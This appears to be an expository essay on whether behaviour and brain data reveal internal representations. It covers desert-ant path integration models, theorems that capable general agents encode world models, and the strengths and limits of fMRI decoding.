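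Gallistel argues partly from what the ant has to remember and for how long. It adds up its movements for more than an hour, so the running total must not fade in that time. When it finds food, it has to store its current position for the next trip, while the running total keeps changing on the way home. It also remembers odours, views of landmarks, and the sun's position at different times of day. Nobody could predict which of these facts the ant will later have to combine, so he thinks it needs a general store that keeps each one until a computation uses it.

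He also estimates what storing the vector in a molecule would require. Taking the ant's pace as 1 millimetre, he calculates that a kilometre requires a million updates of each of two coordinates, or two million distinguishable values in under an hour. A string of 21 bits can distinguish that many. RNA can hold two bits in each link of its chain, and cells build such chains at 10 to 100 links a second. Storing the vector this way would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, while he estimates that sending a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million.

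The assumed pace is too short, since Wittlinger and his colleagues measured strides of 13 millimetres. A kilometre therefore takes about 77,000 strides, not a million, but this hardly affects the argument because 77,000 values still need 17 bits. The argument also assumes that the ant must distinguish every position on its walk, which is more doubtful. Over 10 metres, ants are often wrong by a metre or more, which is over 70 strides. The store mustn't lose small movements, but it could collect strides into a larger unit before adding them to the total, as a mechanical odometer does with its wheels.

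Molecular storage might have evolved because it is efficient, but its efficiency isn't evidence that ants use it. *The Coding Question* (Gallistel, 2017) discusses more direct evidence from experiments in which other animals learn to blink at a fixed interval after a signal. Electrical recordings imply that a mechanism inside Purkinje cells (neurons in the cerebellum) stores the interval. If so, a neuron can hold a quantity without storing it in its connections. But insects have no cerebellum, and the stored quantity is a single duration, whereas an ant needs a vector that changes with every stride.

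Gallistel also set out problems that he thought network models of dead reckoning could not overcome. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, replied that a model by Bernardet, Bermúdez i Badia and Verschure already solved them. One working model is enough to refute a claim that no network could do dead reckoning, but it doesn't show how the ant does it. *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal*, a theoretical paper of October 2026, makes a similar but more general point by proving that an architecture built for navigating with maps could carry out any computation, given the usual idealisations. This weakens the case that flexible computation needs a separate symbolic system, though the result isn't about ants.

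### A running sum in eight directions

Insects have a plausible circuit for the running sum in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain that also contains a compass. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* describes the compass as a ring attractor, a ring of cells in which a single bump of activity sustains itself. The bump moves round the ring as the insect turns, so its position gives the insect's heading.

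Stone and colleagues proposed a model of path integration in bees that uses this compass, which *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* summarises. The compass cells represent the heading along eight directions, 45° apart. Another population of cells, called CPU4, accumulates a speed signal that depends on the heading. In a simplified version, the group of cells for direction *d* adds *s* cos(*θ* − *d*) at every stride, which is the distance the insect has moved in that group's direction. After the three-leg walk, the groups would hold these totals in metres:

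| N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0 | 49.5 | 30.0 | −7.1 | −40.0 | −49.5 | −30.0 | 7.1 |

Around the ring, the eight totals follow one cycle of a sine wave. The wave's height, 50, is the insect's distance from the nest, and its peak, at 37° east of north, gives the insect's direction from the nest. Some of these totals are negative, and cells can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would have to add a constant to all eight. The next stride adds a much smaller wave with the same period. Two sine waves with the same period always add up to another with that period, so the ring still holds a single vector. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which maps the wiring of this region in the fruit fly, suggests that this may be why one set of cells there reshapes the bump into a sine wave.

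The model has the structure that Piantadosi and Gallistel's proof requires, though it spreads two coordinates over eight groups of cells. It doesn't explain how the CPU4 cells keep their totals for an hour, and they must still meet Gallistel's requirement that the total not leak. There is some evidence for the arithmetic. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024) cites work, including recordings from flies, showing that the central complex adds vectors. But adding vectors from moment to moment is a different task from maintaining a sum over a long walk, and Gallistel would object that such recordings show only correlations.

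An insect that returns to a food source needs a second vector besides the running sum. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, extended the bee model to store such vectors in the strengths of synapses. When the insect finds food, the synapses of a memory neuron store the current pattern of the eight totals. Activating that neuron later restores the pattern, and the insect steers to remove the difference between the stored vector and its present one. Le Moël and colleagues describe these additions as hypothetical. In effect, they gave the circuit the read-write memory that Gallistel demanded, but they put it in the synapses, and he thinks memory is probably stored elsewhere.

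Bumblebees have neurons with the anatomy that this extension requires, and *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports 15 to 20 of them in each half of the brain. If each neuron holds a single vector, a bumblebee can remember a few dozen places at most. Storage in molecules would not have such a low limit. One could therefore compare the two ideas by counting how many food sites a bee can reach by vector memory alone, although it would be hard to stop the bee from using landmarks.

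### Cooling the home vector

The ant might instead keep its home vector in ongoing activity, as the compass does with the heading. A bump attractor would store the quantity as the position of a self-sustaining bump of activity, and each stride would push the bump a little farther along. *Can the Insect Path Integration Memory be a Bump Attractor?*, a 2022 preprint, tested this common hypothesis and found its predictions inconsistent with ants' homing behaviour.

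Cooling provides a more direct test. When an insect gets cold enough, it loses consciousness and much of its brain activity stops. If the home vector existed only in that activity, the insect should have lost it by the time it warmed up. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, found that cooling damages the beetles' memory. Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues, in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, found that ants that had recovered from the cold still set off in the correct direction but remembered the distance less well.

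The surviving direction is evidence against a store that consists only of ongoing activity. The ring of eight totals could explain it if cooling reduced every total in the same proportion. If each group kept 40 per cent of its total, the wave's height would fall from 50 to 20 but its peak would stay at 37°, so the ant would run the right way and stop after 20 metres. Two coordinates stored in molecules could fail in the same way, with 30 and 40 becoming 12 and 16. A brain that stored distance and direction separately could also lose one and keep the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether the store is in synapses or molecules.

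### Shortcuts without a map

An ant that remembers two food sites may be able to go directly from one to the other, across ground it has never walked. Many researchers have taken such shortcuts as a sign that an animal has a cognitive map, an overall spatial representation of its foraging area. This is another necessity argument, since they assume that new shortcuts are impossible without a map.

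Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, challenged this premise by building an artificial network that could take shortcuts without such a map. The network combines path integration with a bank of independent memory elements for landmarks, and a separate motivation network helps determine which elements are active. No part of it assembles the memories into an overall layout.

Subtracting an ant's current vector from its stored vector for another site gives the shortcut to that site. Suppose that site A is 10 metres east of the nest and site B is 10 metres north. An ant at A has a current vector of (10, 0) and a stored vector for B of (0, 10). The difference is (−10, 10), so B lies about 14 metres to the north-west. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024) proposes that real ants find new shortcuts by comparing vectors like this. An ant that finds no food at A first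 searches around the site. As the search keeps failing, the vector for A loses influence, and the vector for B can start to guide the ant instead.

Cruse and Wehner's network shows that a shortcut alone doesn't prove an ant has a map in their sense, whether or not ants work like the network. But the disagreement is partly about the word "map". The vectors for A and B both start at the nest, so anyone who could read them could draw all three places on a sheet of paper, and some people would already call that a map. Under either definition, an ant that can run from A to B on demand must have kept, in some form, enough information about both places to determine the direction and distance between them.

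## Artificial agents that can pursue many goals

The proofs about ants concern a single task, getting home. An agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment gives an investigator much more evidence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a varied set of goals, an investigator can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. The theorem recovers probabilities, such as the chance that a door opens when the agent pushes it, whereas state-counting proofs show which histories a machine must keep apart.

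### What the theorem assumes

A warehouse robot might have a fixed number of possible states and actions. If it pushes a certain stiff door, it gets through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. The 0.3 is a transition probability, written *P*ₛₛ′(*a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A full table of these probabilities would be enough to simulate the warehouse. Richens and colleagues call a good approximation of this table a world model, whereas some other researchers use the term for a representation of the current state alone.

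The robot always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the robot can get from any state to any other. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action for each goal and history. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals consist of several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

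The failure rate *d* compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small subset of them. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or design, except that its policy never chooses at random.

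### Reading a probability from the first step

To find the probability that a push gets the robot through the door, the investigator gives it an either-or goal. If the robot first steps left, it succeeds when at most *k* of its next ten pushes get it through, and if it first steps right, it succeeds when more than *k* do. The robot has to return to the door after each push, but it has no time limit. Its first step commits it to one branch, so the investigator doesn't need to observe anything after that step.

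| *k* | Chance of success after stepping left | Chance of success after stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot steps right when *k* is 2 or less and left when it is 3 or more. The investigator sees the switch at 3 and estimates the probability as 3/10. Any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce the same switch, so the investigator needs goals with more pushes to get a finer estimate.

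An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the worse branch as long as that branch is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, it can therefore make a mistake at *k* = 2 or *k* = 3 but not at 1 or 4, so the switch must come at 2, 3 or 4. This gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

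> √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing at the door and one for the outcome, and the first step adds another, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. For *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at depth 51 and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at depth 201 (100 pushes). For an agent with a failure rate of 0.75, the bound falls to 0.1 only at depth 201. Even a poor agent therefore reveals accurate probabilities if its failure rate is no higher than 0.75 on very long goals.

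The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For *P* = 0.01 and a perfect agent at depth 201, the error bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability. Agents that are imperfect or can handle only short goals may therefore treat some rare events as impossible.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices put no limit on the probability that a given action has a given effect. Suppose the robot must be through the door at the next step, and it pushes the door rather than kicking it. Pushing must be at least as likely to work as kicking, but both could work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The agent's choices can still show which of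 two actions is at least as good, but that is far less information than a world model contains.

Short-sighted agents also help explain what is wrong with the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted that policy as a model, but it could prescribe the same action in every state. For example, if the best way to keep a room at a steady temperature were to leave the window shut in all weather, that policy would count as a model of the weather even though it never responds to it.

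The objection seems right, but the either-or goals avoid the problem. At *k* = 0, a robot that always stepped left would have only a 3 per cent chance of success, whereas stepping right would give it 97 per cent. Nayebi (2026) also argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a goal requires several coordinated steps.

### Testing the procedure

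Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. The simplified goals offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. At the stiff door, failing three times in a row is more likely than getting through once (0.34 against 0.30), but failing four times in a row is less likely (0.24). If a robot picks the more likely option in both cases, its choices show that the probability of getting through on one try is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

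The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience greatly reduced the error. Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, presumably because the agents' own knowledge of the environment then limited the accuracy.

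These agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, they failed completely on some goals no matter how much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, for which the theorem gives no useful bound. The average error was still small. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, like the theorem's bound, as agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 0.04.

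Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate. The estimate in that proof adds up the agent's choices over all values of *k*, so with 25 pushes, one wrong choice changes it by only 1/25. This makes it less surprising that a few complete failures did little harm in the experiment.

A more important limitation is that the experiment tested only model-based agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its wandering and used these estimates to choose its actions. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment does show that the procedure can recover a world model from choices. But the experimenters had designed the agents to have such a model, and they did not test agents trained without one, for which the theorem is most interesting.

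### Information in a policy and a component that the agent uses

The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, but not that any part of the agent stores them. Three robots could take the same first step for every either-or goal about the door while storing different things. One stores the number 0.3 and calculates which branch is more likely to succeed. Another stores only the switching points, which are 3 for ten pushes, 7 for 25 and 30 for 100. The third stores a list of goals with a first step beside each, like Block's table of conversations. The investigator would get the same estimate from all three, but only the first has a single number that an engineer could change from 0.3 to 0.6 to alter all its choices about the door.

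Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other specific purpose. The conference proceedings list the article as *General agents need world models*, and "need" could easily suggest that the agent consults its model. "Contain" is closer to the theorem, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the model is a separate part of the agent.

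They present the result partly as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations because the world is its own best model. The answer is only partial, since the robot with the list has no explicit representation of the door's probability. The theorem does support their practical conclusion that training such a general agent requires somehow giving it the information in a world model, which will be hard where the environment is hard to learn.

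If the investigator doesn't know that the robot is competent, its choices show only which probability it acts on, and that probability may be wrong. She could test its competence by letting it carry out the goals, but then she would see the door open or stay shut hundreds of times and could estimate the probability from how often it opened. The procedure is therefore most useful when she has some other reason to believe the agent is competent.

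Richens and colleagues compare their method with probing, which interpretability researchers have used to read the state of a board from the activations of game-playing networks. Their method needs only the policy, so it would work on a company's model whose weights are private. The same procedure applies to every agent that meets the assumptions, whereas researchers have to train each probe for a particular network and may have to retrain it if the network changes. Because the probe is trained, it is also unclear whether the information was in the network or partly in the probe. Their method also recovers how the environment changes, while a probe usually recovers only the environment's present state. But an agent that knows a lot and plans badly may make poor choices, and a probe might then find knowledge that can't be inferred from those choices.

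They also argue that since the activations determine the policy, a general agent's activations must encode a world model too. This is true of the activations for all goals together. But for any one goal, the activations only have to determine the next action, so the number 0.3 need not be present in any single run. A probe could therefore fail to find it even though the policy as a whole determines it.

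Researchers often follow a probe with an intervention that edits the activations as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that such evidence can be circular, because requiring an agent to respond consistently to these changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model. The warning is fair if someone assumes the consistent response, but an editing experiment can fail, so a response that matches the prediction is still some evidence that the network has a world model.

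### Agents that adapt to changed environments

The footnote relies on an earlier theorem about agents that make one kind of decision under many changes to the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that still decides well after a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which includes what would happen if someone intervened on a variable. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment. If the treatment lowers fever, a normal temperature is much weaker evidence that a patient has no infection. Records of fevers and infections don't by themselves show which causes the other, but the doctor has to know, because if fevers caused infections, the treatment would prevent infections too.

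The proof again relies on finding the point at which a decision switches. In a simplified case, a doctor can't examine anyone and should treat everybody on the ward if more than half are infected. The investigator describes wards in which an accident has infected a random share *q* of the patients and left the rest as they were. If the usual infection rate is *r*, the new rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. If the doctor starts to treat everyone once *q* passes 0.375, the investigator can infer that *r* is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

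Richens and Everitt can recover the causal relations among everything that affects the outcome, for almost all environments, by mixing changes to all the variables in this way. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some of the weaker causal links. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding condition. The proof also covers only decisions that don't change anything in the environment that affects the outcome, such as classifying an image. It doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, though Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended.

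Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. An agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging environment can predict what its actions will do from the transition probabilities, but these generally don't show which of two variables causes the other when both change together.

### Random choices and hidden states

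The 2025 proof excludes agents that sometimes choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both. For agents that choose at random, the investigator records which first step the agent is more likely to take, and the failure rate must be below one half. A robot could reach a failure rate of one half by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, since exactly one branch is right, and the investigator would learn nothing about the door from its choices.

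Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to be good at such complicated goals. With 25 pushes, the original either-or goal covers 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of successes and failures, while a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures covers only two. The error with these simpler goals shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the robot. The robot may never know whether it is at the door or has got through it. But the goals still refer to the true states, and there is no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires, and no other way of moving gives it a better chance. It only has to choose carefully at the first step, and Cifuentes observes that this just takes the arithmetic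 to work out which branch is likelier. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, it could act optimally in such a warehouse without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

These observations also apply partly to the original theorem. Giving an agent an either-or goal about the door is almost the same as asking it directly for one probability. A robot might be excellent at deliveries and repairs but poor at choosing between "at most seven" and "more than seven" successes, and we could then learn little about it from the theorem. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough, but they leave identifying them to future work.

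Nayebi defines success in terms of observations and reaches a different conclusion about hidden states. Different environments can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't in general determine the transition probabilities, but it does constrain the agent's memory. Suppose two equally common histories end with the same observation, but a certain event follows the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The agent must bet on whether the event will happen. If its memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both, and it will win half its bets on average when it could have won 80 per cent. That is a failure rate of 0.375 relative to the best possible, so any agent that does better on these bets must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. This extends the state-counting argument to chance events and imperfect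 agents.

An agent's bets may reveal little about an event's probability, even if the agent bets optimally. An agent that bets on an event with a probability of 0.6 would also bet on it if the probability were 0.9, so Nayebi adds a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If an optimal agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning, but not to one with an 80 per cent chance, the event's probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

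## Reading thoughts from brain scans

The arguments about ants and robots start from behaviour, whereas brain-scan research starts from activity inside the brain. Since about 2001, researchers have trained classifiers to identify what a person is seeing, hearing or imagining from this activity. Some of these decoders now produce whole passages of text. Critics argue that such studies show only which broad kinds of content a region's activity varies with, not the code the brain uses or the operations it carries out.

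### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures oxygen in the blood. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, extra blood flows there and brings more oxygen than the neurons use up. Oxygenated blood has slightly different magnetic properties from deoxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the difference. The signal is slow compared with neurons, which act within milliseconds. According to *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (Guest and Love, 2017), it starts about 2 seconds after the neural activity, peaks at 5 to 6 seconds and returns to normal at around 10.

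The signal is also coarse. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks often 2 or 3 millimetres across, and gives one number for each. A voxel holds roughly a million neurons, so very different patterns of firing can produce the same number. Guest and Love compare this with addition, where 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8, and someone who sees only the 8 can't tell which sum produced it. The signal also blurs together activity from different moments. In one story that researchers have played to people in scanners, the speaker says 27 words in the first ten seconds, and the signal from the first word has barely faded when she says the 27th.

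### Training and testing a decoder

Suppose a volunteer looks at 100 faces and 100 houses while the scanner records 50 voxels. Each picture produces 50 numbers, one per voxel. A linear classifier, the usual kind of decoder, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "face" if the total is above a threshold and "house" if it isn't. The researcher finds the weights that work best on half of the pictures and then tests the classifier on the other half. The separate test is needed because 50 adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in the training data even if the voxels carry no information about the pictures.

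With two equally common options, the chance level is 50 per cent. A decoder that guesses on 100 test pictures will get 60 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, and many researchers would therefore accept a score of 60 as evidence that the scans contain information about the pictures. A decoder described as "significantly above chance" can thus get 40 pictures in 100 wrong.

A good score doesn't show which voxels hold the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why with a case of two voxels. Here are some invented readings of that kind:

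| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| House | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| House | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Voxel 1's signal is higher by 1 for a face than for a house, but its noise is much larger than that difference. Voxel 2 contains the same noise and nothing else. Subtracting voxel 2 from voxel 1 removes the noise and separates faces from houses perfectly, so the classifier will give voxel 2 a large negative weight. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of information would wrongly conclude that voxel 2 responds to the pictures.

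If a researcher trains a classifier on brain activity evoked by one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tests it on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs, it should succeed even with activity from the retina, because any two different images affect the retina differently. To argue that a region groups cats together, she has to test the classifier on responses to photographs of other cats and dogs.

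### From object categories to sentences

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed six volunteers pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses, cats, chairs, shoes and bottles. They split each person's scans in half and compared the patterns of activity in ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half resembled the pattern for shoes in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for bottles. About 96 per cent of the comparisons were correct, while guessing would have given 50 per cent.

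Many researchers had regarded the fusiform face area, a small patch of this cortex, as a specialised module for faces. Haxby and colleagues could still distinguish faces from other objects when they left that patch out of the analysis, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein note in *Decoding the Brain* (2017). The older method of averaging activity over a whole region would have missed this. But the categories were all broad, and the experimenters had chosen them in advance.

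Two decades later, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) tried to decode continuous language in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They built a separate decoder for each of three people, who had each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. They first fitted an encoding model to each person's data, which predicts the activity of every voxel from the words the person is hearing. To decode a new story, the system uses a language model to propose several ways to continue the text so far, and the encoding model to predict the brain activity that each would cause. It keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the scan, then extends them in the same way.

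All three people heard the same test story, told by a woman who has run away from an angry man. The table shows three moments from the story beside the decoders' output.

| In the story | First person's decoder | Second person's decoder | Third person's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker has no driver's license yet | "i had to get my license to drive" | "decided to call a friend and ask him to drive" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
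| She and a stranger both went to college | "college on the east coast" | "a state university" | "high school and college" |
| The stranger washes dogs and wants to be a vet | a degree in art history and a PhD | electrical work and computer science | programming and teaching |

The decoders clearly picked up something about driving and about college. At the third moment they seem to have picked up study and work but not animals. They got other passages completely wrong. The speaker mentions cigarettes ten times in the first six and a half minutes, but none of the three decoders produces the word in that time.

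Scores for the whole story are consistent with this impression. The word error rate is the number of word changes needed to turn the decoded text into the true text, divided by the number of words in the true text. It was between 92 and 94 per cent for the three people, barely better than the rate of about 96 per cent for text that the language model produced without brain data. The decoded text did much better on a measure of similarity in meaning, scoring above chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points.

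NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) also reports that when people imagined telling one of five short stories, researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. The decoder also gave rough descriptions of silent films. If people named animals in their heads while a story played, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story. The sound reaching their ears was the same, so the decoder must depend on something that changes with attention, and not simply on the brain's response to sound.

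A decoder trained on one person's scans failed on another's, and training each decoder took 16 hours of scanning. In a simulation, Tang and colleagues found that each additional training session helped less than the one before. In 2025 Tang and his colleague Alexander Huth reported that existing decoders could be adapted to a new person with about an hour of that person's recordings, even if the person had only watched silent films.

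*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and trained networks to predict a language model's numerical representation of the text directly from the scans. Training on all eight people's data together worked no better than training on each person separately. In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa generated written descriptions of short videos from the scans of people watching them. The descriptions were accurate enough to identify the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. Shuffling the words of a description made it less useful for identifying the video, which suggests that the scans held some information about who did what to whom, as well as about topics.

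Recordings of the brain's electrical or magnetic activity from outside the head avoid fMRI's delay. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used such recordings to decode single words from 723 people, who read or heard five million words in all. Their system could decode some words absent from its training data. Words were easier to decode when people read them than when they heard them, and performance kept rising with more data.

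### What a successful decode leaves open

Five years after Haxby's experiment, the cognitive neuropsychologist Max Coltheart asked in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?* whether any imaging result had helped decide between competing psychological theories. He examined studies others had offered as successes and concluded that none had. Suppose one theory claims that people read by sounding words out and another that they recognise words whole. Activity in a brain region during reading supports neither theory unless one predicted it and the other ruled it out, and most such theories make no predictions about blood flow.

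Coltheart wrote before most decoding studies, but his objection applies to many of them. Every theory of vision is consistent with the brain responding differently to faces and houses, so a classifier that distinguishes the two responses with 96 per cent accuracy doesn't favour any one theory.

Gallistel, who argued that ants need a read-write memory, complains that neuroscientists have no code book for the brain. Anyone who knows the genetic code can work out the chain of amino acids that a newly discovered gene specifies, but nobody can decode a pattern of firing this way. He also objects that the evidence is purely correlational, and that the same firing can occur with many different facts. A neuron may fire 20 times a second at the sight of a friend, at a loud noise and during a hard sum, and an observer can't tell from the rate alone which of these has happened.

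The language decoders slightly weaken Gallistel's complaint about the code book. Their encoding models predict how voxels will respond to sentences that were not in the training data. But each voxel measures blood flow in a block of a million neurons, which doesn't show how those neurons encode anything, so the main part of the complaint still stands.

Ritchie and colleagues focus on an inference they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They count a pattern as representing information only if the rest of the brain uses the pattern because of the information it carries. They collect examples of the dictum from experiments and reviews, and NIH's account of the language decoder contains another. The decoder could reproduce most of the same word sequences from prefrontal activity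 alone, or from a region further back alone, and NIH interprets this as suggesting that each region separately represents words and phrases. The result shows that each region's activity varies with the words and phrases. But one region might do all the understanding while the other receives a copy of the information and uses it for something else, or doesn't use it at all.

Defenders of the dictum rely on the simplicity of linear classifiers. A sufficiently complex decoder could extract almost any information from almost any neural activity, such as a friend's identity from retinal activity, so its success would show little. A linear classifier only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, which is roughly what a single neuron can do. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore treat linear decodability as a sign that information is "explicit", meaning that a neuron receiving the activity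 as input could extract the information directly.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers will use any difference between conditions that helps. Their best example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Electrode recordings have shown in some detail how neurons there respond to the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of the area. Yet nobody is sure what the classifiers pick up, because the voxels are too coarse to resolve the clusters of neurons that share a preferred orientation. Perhaps each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons for one orientation than for another. The signal might also come from unevenness in the way V1 maps the visual field, or from the edges of the striped patterns that experimenters use. So even where the brain does represent the decoded property, the classifier may be using something else.

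Motion is a clearer example of how ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy can get their roles backwards. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier decoded the direction of motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5 (also called MT+). Yet most neurons in V5 respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A later study traced the difference in accuracy to a bias in the responses of the early visual areas that V5 lacks.

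Another, simpler problem with comparing the classifier to a neuron is that their inputs differ, even if both compute weighted sums. The next neuron along receives impulses from particular cells, while the classifier receives measurements of blood oxygen, which no neuron takes as input.

Behaviour can help to show whether the brain uses the information a decoder finds. Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged the shapes of objects, and could decode the kind of shape from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, which is further along the visual pathway. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only when people answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked equally well whether or not they were right. This suggests that the answers depended on the lateral occipital cortex, although a region could also carry accurate shape information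 on correct trials without driving the answer.

Ritchie and colleagues go further and ask for a psychological model that links the patterns to behaviour in detail. Classical models of perception predict that people respond faster to a stimulus far from the boundary between two categories than to one close to it. In two studies by Carlson and Ritchie, people responded faster when the brain pattern was farther from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, since a classifier that exploited an irrelevant bias would be unlikely to predict reaction times. It is still a correlation, without the kind of test that silencing neurons provides in animals.

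### Faces that the scanner missed

Decoders can also fail to find information that is there. Checking this directly requires both scans and recordings from single neurons. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) used both in macaque monkeys, which have patches of cortex that respond strongly to faces. The monkeys saw pictures of five men from five angles, as the blogger Neuroskeptic describes in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*. The experimenters recorded from neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, with only one monkey in both groups.

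Scans of every patch showed which way a face was turned. They didn't show whose face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain encoded identity very strongly. In a patch called AL, the neurons encoded both identity and viewpoint, but the scans revealed only viewpoint.

Dubois and colleagues put the difference down to where the neurons sit. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to lie close together, and neurons that prefer the same person are scattered. Suppose 2,000 neurons respond to man A and another 2,000 to man B, spread over two voxels:

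| | Left voxel | Right voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered, man A appears | 1,500 active | 500 active |
| Clustered, man B appears | 500 active | 1,500 active |
| Scattered, man A appears | 1,000 active | 1,000 active |
| Scattered, man B appears | 1,000 active | 1,000 active |

An electrode next to any of these neurons could tell the men apart in both arrangements. The scanner can do so only if the neurons cluster. (Real scattering would leave small imbalances between the voxels, but these can easily disappear in the noise.)

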